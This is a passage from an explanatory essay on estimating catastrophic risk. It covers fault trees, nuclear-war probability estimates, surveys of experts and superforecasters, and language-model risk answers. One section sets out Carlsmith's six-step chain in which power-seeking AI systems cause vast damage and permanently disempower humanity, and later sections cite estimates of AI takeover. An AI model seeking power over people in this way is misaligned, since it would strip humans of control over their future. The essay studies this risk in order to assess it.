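An analyst first lists the routes to the disaster and splits each route into steps. The analyst then estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities to get the risk from that route. If a fault occurs once in ten years, and each of two safeguards then fails one time in ten, the risk is 0.1% a year. Five such routes carry a total risk of about 0.5% a year. Adding the risks works only when the numbers are small, because it double-counts cases where two routes both lead to disaster. For example,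 two independent routes at 50% each carry a combined risk of 75%, while adding them would give 100%. A diagram that combines the routes in this way is called a fault tree.

### The Concorde's tires

Hellman explains the method with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had never had a fatal crash before July 2000. That month a tire hit debris on the runway and burst, the tire ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Because Concordes flew rarely, this single crash gave them a rate of 11.64 aircraft lost per million flights. No version of the Boeing 737 had a rate above 1.25.

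The early steps in the chain of events that led to Concorde's crash in 2000 had already happened many times. Concorde tires failed about once in 1,500 flights, 67 times as often as those of the Airbus A340, and 6 of 57 failures had pierced a fuel tank. That is one pierced tank in about 14,000 flights. Anyone who had counted only crashes would have put the risk at zero the day before the accident.

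Hellman suggests estimating the probabilities of the later steps from fuel leaks on other aircraft. If those records had shown that one leak in ten causes a fire and that half of such fires destroy the plane, the estimate before anyone had died would have been 3.5 losses per million flights, nearly three times the 737's worst figure.

Estimating the risk of the Concorde crash looks easier in hindsight than it was. The day before the crash, Air France found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes. Other Concordes had lost pieces of their rudders in flight, and engineers had listed 55 significant risks in the engines. An analyst would have had to estimate the probability of all these routes to a crash without knowing which one mattered.

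### Hellman's limits for nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence is harder to analyze than an airliner because crises vary by degrees, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails, and because human decisions affect almost every step. Hellman therefore tries to estimate only the order of magnitude. He rules out an annual risk of 10% as too high and 0.1% as too low, and settles on about 1%, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense with a doctorate in mathematics, agrees with him.

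The survival record supports the upper limit, since it makes an average risk of 10% a year very unlikely. The support for the lower limit is much weaker. Hellman argues that a risk of 0.1% a year would let current policies continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely. There has been one major crisis in 66 years, which suggests 15 in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war. The probability of at least one war would be 99.8% if each crisis had a one in three chance of causing one, but only 14% if each had a 1 in 100 chance.

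The thousand years are not really needed. One crisis every 66 years produces an annual risk above 0.1% only if each crisis has more than a 6.6% chance of becoming a nuclear war. Anyone who accepts the lower limit must already believe that the chance is this high or that other routes add the remaining risk.

In *Reflections*, another chapter of the same book, Scouras distrusts any projection of nuclear risk beyond about a decade. He doubts calculations that compound a constant risk until catastrophe becomes inevitable, because the world changes too quickly for the risk to stay constant. Hellman replies in a note that his estimate covers the next few decades at most. Scouras's objection barely affects the annual figure, but it weakens Hellman's claim that a newborn child faces a lifetime risk of 25% to 92%, which assumes a constant rate for 85 years.

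Even if both limits are right, they do not single out 1%. An annual risk of 0.2% or 5% would also fall between them.

### One crisis, one judgment

The simplest chain has only two numbers:

annual risk = major crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war

One major crisis in the 71 years to 2026 is a rate of 1.4% a year. Multiplying this by Bundy's odds that the 1962 crisis would lead to nuclear war, 1 in 100, gives an annual risk of 0.014%. The lower of Kennedy's odds, one in three, gives 0.47%. Over a century, the risk is 1.4% with Bundy's odds and 38% with Kennedy's. The estimates differ only in this judgment of the odds, and nobody can check it by counting past events.

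The rate of crises is uncertain too. If the true rate were one every 20 years, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no more than one in 71 years. If it were one every 500 years, there would be a 13% chance of seeing at least one in that time.

| Chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war | One crisis in 20 years | One in 71 years | One in 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
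| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 3 | 1.7% | 0.47% | 0.07% |

Hellman had used a longer chain in 2008, which Baum and colleagues describe. He estimated that 0.06 events a year could start a major crisis, and that each had a one in three chance of doing so. He put the chance of a crisis leading to the first use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for that use escalating to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives a yearly chance of full-scale war of 0.02% to 0.5%. Baum and colleagues object that he gave no range for the first two numbers, although they came from just three possible starting events. Hellman has since merged those two steps into one, because fewer numbers leave less room for mistakes and unconscious bias.

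To estimate the probability of steps that have never happened, Hellman suggests using war games and disagreements between commanders. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Since one of the two was willing to take the risk, Hellman offers 50% as a first estimate of the probability that the British general would have agreed. Two people are a very small sample, so the estimate would need much more evidence before anyone relied on it.

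### War by false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The paper follows the American warning procedure and assumes that Russia's is similar.

When one set of sensors detects a possible missile, officers hold a conference to examine it. They held between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second set of sensors seems to confirm the launch, they hold a more serious conference. These happened either twice a year or not at all. The next step is to brief the president on whether to launch. No American warning is known to have gone that far.

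The decision to launch is the step with the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Podvig doubts some of that story. For steps that had never gone wrong, they started from the same assumption as Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the risk next time is one in three after a single safe outcome. They acknowledge that the weaknesses of their approach may be most obvious at this step.

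| Assumption about leaders | Average annual risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few combinations of assumptions produce very high risks. The 2% average is also higher than Hellman's 1% for nuclear war from all causes. The two estimates can't both be correct, but each is so uncertain that they hardly conflict.

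Barrett and colleagues assumed that a US–Russian crisis had an average probability of about 2.7% a year and would last 13 to 30 days. For crises this rare to produce an average risk of 1% a year, each must have roughly a one in three chance of causing a war by false alarm alone, so anyone who finds that chance too high should also reject the 1% estimate.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, the median risk would fall to 0.5%. If the estimated chance that a leader would launch is ten times too high, all three figures are also about ten times too high, but moving both fleets would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

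### Fourteen scenarios and no numbers

Baum and colleagues tried to include every important route to nuclear war and found 14. Six begin with a real threat that is not a nuclear attack. The threat can be a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and each can escalate deliberately or inadvertently. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack has started, perhaps because of faulty equipment, a military exercise or an accidental explosion. The total is

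wars per year = (threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that one leads to a launch)

They did not fill in the numbers, because doing so would have required considerable guesswork and the answer would probably have been badly wrong.

Scouras thinks that a model of this kind can be useful even without numbers. Experts have to specify which outcome they mean and how it could come about, which shows them where they disagree. If they do add numbers and the range is enormous, that at least undermines any confidence that the risk is low. But he warns that the method's main successes have been with engineered systems. It is much less mature where people can adapt, as when a terrorist who finds one route guarded chooses another. A National Academy of Sciences report sharply criticized the US government's elaborate attempt to apply the method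 to bioterrorism.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to misaligned AI. His argument concerns systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He assigned a probability to each of six steps happening by 2070.

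| Step | Credence, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
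| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's answer of about 5% was sensitive to the values he chose for the steps, ranging from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high ones. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five credences by only about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the result. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), his estimate of the chance that advanced AI will destroy or disempower humanity was still in double digits.

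The original numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Recent progress in AI makes the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain and changing nothing else raises the estimate to about 10%. But the third credence may also need to change. Carlsmith chose 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and that reason is weaker if the systems arrive decades early.

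### Steps that affect one another

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the analyst treats the steps as independent when they share causes. Hellman's 25% estimate of the chance that B-59 would fire its torpedo assumes that two officers each had an independent 50% chance of deciding to fire. If one would always have followed the other, the chance was 50%.

A crisis can affect several steps at once. Baum and colleagues point out that it makes threats and certain false alarms more common, and makes leaders more likely to act on them. Suppose there is a crisis 1% of the time. In calm periods there is one serious false alarm a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a launch. In a crisis, alarms come at a rate of ten a year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a launch. The annual risk is about 0.1%. But averaging the alarm rate and the chance of a launch separately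 over the whole year, then multiplying the two averages, gives 0.012%, which is more than eight times too low.

The usual reply is that the method already requires each step to take account of the earlier ones, so failing to do this is a mistake in using the method, not a flaw in it. Analysts can also separate crises from calm periods. Barrett and colleagues did so, but still assumed that most of their uncertain inputs were unrelated to one another.

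Another difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that people struggle to imagine having really learned that the earlier steps came true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's interest in preventing it, that would be evidence that the people in charge were less competent than expected. The chance of the next step should then be higher than it looks today.

### Routes that nobody included

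A chain covers only the routes its author wrote down. Even if every number in Carlsmith's table were right, 5% would be a lower limit on the risk from AI. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit the six steps. He left out catastrophes that do not involve misaligned AI seeking power, such as AI giving power to the wrong people.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a way to keep one large group of routes from disappearing. They divide existential risk according to whether the world first goes through a catastrophe on the scale of civilization:

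existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to permanent loss) + chance of permanent loss without one

Permanent loss here means extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent end to human influence over the future. The last term of the formula, the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, covers gradual disempowerment. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance that a catastrophe would lead to permanent loss, and a 3% chance of permanent loss without one. The total is 5%, but an analyst who considers only catastrophes will report 2%.

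The formula requires no assumption of independence, and it covers every case because a catastrophe either happens or does not. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and the formula does not show how a loss would happen or why it would be permanent. They also warn against multiplying separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment after a catastrophe. If each chance is 90%, multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three, but the true chance could be as high as 90% if the same failures would cause all three.

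Dividing the risk this way also helps in judging precautions. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, mostly by preventing disasters that people would have recovered from. The risk of permanent loss from catastrophe might then fall from 2% to 1.5%, even though the chance that a remaining catastrophe leads to permanent loss rises from 20% to 50%.

Adding the missing routes could only raise the total, but the included routes may be overestimated. Barrett and colleagues thought their model probably had both problems. They also checked their averages against 37 years without an inadvertent war, but that record could rule out only averages above about 8% a year.

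### Chains that are too long

Yudkowsky calls another error the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give a step a probability close to 100%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. Six steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and 20 steps give 12%. An author can also make catastrophe look likely by splitting survival into steps. If survival requires people to notice a danger, agree about it, find a solution and all adopt it, giving each step 80% leaves only a 41% chance of survival.

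Carlsmith tested his estimate by shortening the chain to three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%. He also rewrote the argument as a case for expecting to avoid catastrophe and got about 95%. He admits that these checks prove little, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. He also points out that a short chain can hide the many steps that some disasters require.

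The probability people give to a whole argument can differ from the one implied by their probabilities for its steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports how superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, judged the six steps of the same argument for the company Good Judgment. They gave 5% for the permanent loss of human power, 40% for its being an existential catastrophe, and 1% for all six steps together. Since 5% of 40% is 2%, the first four steps would need a combined probability of 50% to produce that 1%, whereas Carlsmith's own figure for those four was 14%.

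A group's typical estimates for each step in a chain may multiply to less than its typical estimate for the whole, even if no individual forecaster has made a mistake. But a single forecaster whose estimates differ in this way should review the steps and decide which number to change. Either the estimate for one of the steps is too low, or the overall estimate includes routes that the chain leaves out.

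## Asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can ask experts and forecasters directly how likely a catastrophe is, instead of modeling the chain of events that would lead to it. They can draw on everything they know, including routes to disaster that no analyst has written down. But nobody can check the answers before they are needed, and small changes to the question can alter them enormously.

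In a survey, many people answer once. In a tournament, forecasters earn rewards for accuracy and can often argue with one another. In a panel, the same people answer repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Rewarding accuracy is a problem for questions about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward if extinction happened. Some tournaments therefore use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but a forecaster can also score well by guessing the prevailing opinion.

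### How the question affects the answer

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

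| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| They cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and last rows cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Describing a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

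Questions about dates produced even larger inconsistencies. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. That is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily influenced. But someone who has never thought about the subject may not have a probability in mind until asked for one.

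### Median, mean and who answers

The mean of 16.2% is much higher than the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, for example, would produce these figures. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 65%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median describes a typical respondent well, and a few careless answers barely affect it. The mean is the better guide for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it allows for the chance that the worried minority is correct. A report that gives only one of these figures can make the same survey sound reassuring or alarming.

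Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey replied. Suppose 45% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of those who did not reply would have. The share among all the researchers would be 24%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed this much.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report answers to nearly the same question from 89 people who heard Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average increase in that group was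 12 percentage points, more than twice the AI researchers' median estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

People who work on existential risk also give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in that field, gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the danger is large are more likely to choose such a career than people who think it negligible, who may prefer to build AI.

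Skill at building AI also does not guarantee familiarity with the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of the instrumental convergence thesis, so most could not have weighed it and rejected it for good reasons.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

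*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

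These figures cover about 20 years and correspond to annual risks of 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5%. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year implies an 18% chance of nuclear war over the same period, though some nuclear wars would kill fewer than 10 million people.

The more worried participants pointed to current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. The less worried emphasized that deterrence had worked for a long time and that most nuclear states would act rationally. So their disagreement was partly about the role of luck. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the possible wars would begin.

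The experts also estimated how particular events would affect the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. If one person held all these views, futures with an invasion would account for 2.5 of the 5 percentage points, and the risk without an invasion would be about 3.3%. If 2030 passed without an invasion, this person should therefore lower their estimate by about a third, even before allowing for the years that had gone by. Answers like these are more useful than a single total because they can be checked sooner.

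Williams and colleagues list earlier surveys, which asked about very different events.

| Year and respondents | Event | Median | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
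| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The superforecasters' answers are not very consistent. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the event in the 2022 question is at least 80 times as deadly as the one in the 2024 question and should be considerably less likely. Yet the 2022 group also gave it a 1.8% chance by 2050, or about 1.25% over 20 years, which is higher than the 1% the 2024 group gave the much smaller disaster. The two groups may have differed, and views may have changed in two years, but a more likely explanation is that people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

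The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an even wider spread. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

To find out where such disagreements come from, Carnegie held three workshops in 2024 on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. In each workshop, they considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the probability that each crisis would escalate from one level to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear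 attack on a US state. They could also allow for crises that skipped levels. Participants discussed their reasons but kept their estimates private until everyone had submitted them, which reduced the pressure to conform.

The pilot study found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" and attributed it to real disagreement about how wars escalate. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether a country would strike the American mainland if its nuclear forces were attacked with conventional weapons. They agreed that the first nuclear use would most likely be a test or demonstration, and that the United States would probably not respond to one with a nuclear explosion of its own. These workshops' estimates of the chance of "nuclear use" therefore include demonstrations such as a blast over empty ocean.

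These estimates also start from a crisis that has already happened. Comparing them with a forecast for 2045 would require estimating how often such crises occur, and that rate is as uncertain here as it was in the simplest chain of events.

### The tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

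| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' probability estimates differed by a factor of about two for a global catastrophe, but by six or more for every kind of extinction. Wars and pandemics have killed many people, but nobody has seen anything like the last step from mass death to extinction.

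The institute later arranged a longer discussion among 22 people who had disagreed about AI, but months of argument did not close the gap. The worried group, all of them experts, ended with a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, ended with 0.12%, about 170 times lower. If reasonable people still differ this much after hearing each other's arguments, at least one side must be badly wrong, but an outsider cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

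Each group has a plausible weakness. Experts may have chosen their field because the danger already worried them. Superforecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before, which works well for elections and wars but gives them little to start from when an event has never occurred.

### Personal estimates

The best-known personal estimates are Toby Ord's, for existential catastrophe over the hundred years from 2020.

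| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
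| All causes | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total, and the four largest entries make up nearly all of it. Ord says that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%, so the uncertainty about AI risk is much larger than the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and everything in nature. His estimates also take into account humanity's efforts to protect itself.

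In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, ten times the annual risk implied by Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI over a century. Hubinger's figure also covers only extinction, while Ord's includes other existential catastrophes.

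Other researchers have given figures that are just as hard to compare. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions an estimate of about 50%, without a time period, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also mentions a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act could accept it and still think the overall risk is much lower.

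Published lists usually omit these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though it warns that people define "doom" differently. It puts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A list could instead have used his estimates from the same year of 22% for an AI takeover or 20% for the death of most humans.

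### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

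On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

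These four events all reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were unrelated would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. On a typical question, the ratio was only two or three to one.

More recent forecasts have had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd joined a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most predictions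 were lower, but AI reached 94% by September.

AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were especially poor. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

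Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on a test of computer security skills. Forecasters seem to do reasonably well when a trend continues for another year and much worse when it speeds up.

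### What short-term accuracy shows about extinction

The tournament's most and least accurate participants on short-term questions held similar views about existential risk, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but they could not do so from these results.

Small probabilities are also very hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of a series of unrelated disasters and another gives 0.38%, matching the two groups' medians for extinction caused by AI. The chance of seeing no disaster in 100 such questions would be 5% if the first forecaster were right and 68% if the second were. Telling which forecaster was more accurate with much confidence would therefore take about a hundred unrelated questions, and the result would only show how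 well they forecast ordinary disasters. A rule that always predicts no change would also do well on such questions, but it could never predict an extinction.

Short-term results can still change an estimate of extinction risk if the forecaster believes the risk depends on them. A superforecaster in 2022 might have given a 10% probability to very fast AI progress, with a 3% risk of extinction if it happened and 0.1% if it did not. The total risk would have been 0.39%, close to the superforecasters' actual median. Now that the fast progress has happened, this person should give 3%, the same as the experts. Another superforecaster might have given 0.38% because AI seemed controllable at any speed, and would have no reason to change that estimate.

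The surprises of the past few years are therefore a good reason to ask superforecasters for new estimates, but not to replace their old ones with the experts'. Being right about test scores does not show that the experts were also right about whether a very capable AI would seek power or whether people could stop it.

### Why agreement among language models adds little

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) tested whether AI systems would answer more consistently than people. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

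This agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent experts, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include published surveys of experts and probably the question itself. The models referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts in 18% of the explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by later training.

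A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The 241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates if their correlation is 0.5, and to fewer than ten if it is 0.1. Adding thousands more models would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Nobody knows the real correlation or can infer it from the models' close agreement, since they would agree just as closely if they all shared the same mistake.

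Estimates from models released since March 2026 were even closer to one another than those from older models. This could reflect a better understanding of the risk or simply more overlap in training data. Estimates also rose with price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive. This trend is harder to explain by shared training data alone, although Kauk warns that price is only a rough measure of ability.

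Human forecasts have a milder form of the same weakness. Superforecasters learn similar methods, AI safety researchers read the same books, and anyone who gives an estimate today has probably seen several others. The median of a group's forecasts is often more accurate than the individual forecasts, as happened in the tournament, because their separate errors partly cancel out, but this does not remove errors that everyone shares.

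### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can predict car accidents from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There is no comparable record or tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have only personal judgment, which nobody has shown to be reliable on this subject. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

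The usual reply is that every decision implies a judgment about the probability. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk by a tenth and cost $10 billion, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or several years of world output. The measure is then worth buying if the risk is above 0.01%. A government that refuses is acting as though the risk were lower, even if no official mentions a number.

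Officials already reason this way about nuclear war. Carnegie cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The warning apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to deter Moscow. Avoiding numbers can cause mistakes. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success but described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers thought "a real possibility" could mean anything from 20% to 80%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term,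 which left readers to guess how large the risk was.

This reply shows that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, but it does not make the available estimates more reliable. In the example, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both justify spending $10 billion. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 1% to justify it, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The assumed one-tenth reduction is also a guess. If the measure might increase the risk, for example by concentrating power in a few hands, a better estimate of the original danger would not be enough to decide whether to adopt it.

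A decision also shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favor this because they put the risk of extinction at 2% or at 50%, or because they expect job losses and see no extinction risk at all.

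Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. This is the right approach where such policies exist, but it still uses probabilities, since someone has to decide how wide the range should be. If only a high estimate would justify an expensive or coercive measure, the government should have to defend the reasoning behind that estimate, because citizens can't evaluate the number by itself.

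## Allowing for error in the estimate itself

Model error is the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. Even a calculation from physics may contain a mistake, though it can look far more trustworthy than a forecaster's intuition, especially when it gives a tiny risk. The chance of a mistake can be much larger than the calculated risk.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show how to allow for it. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument about its probability is sound. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

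P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

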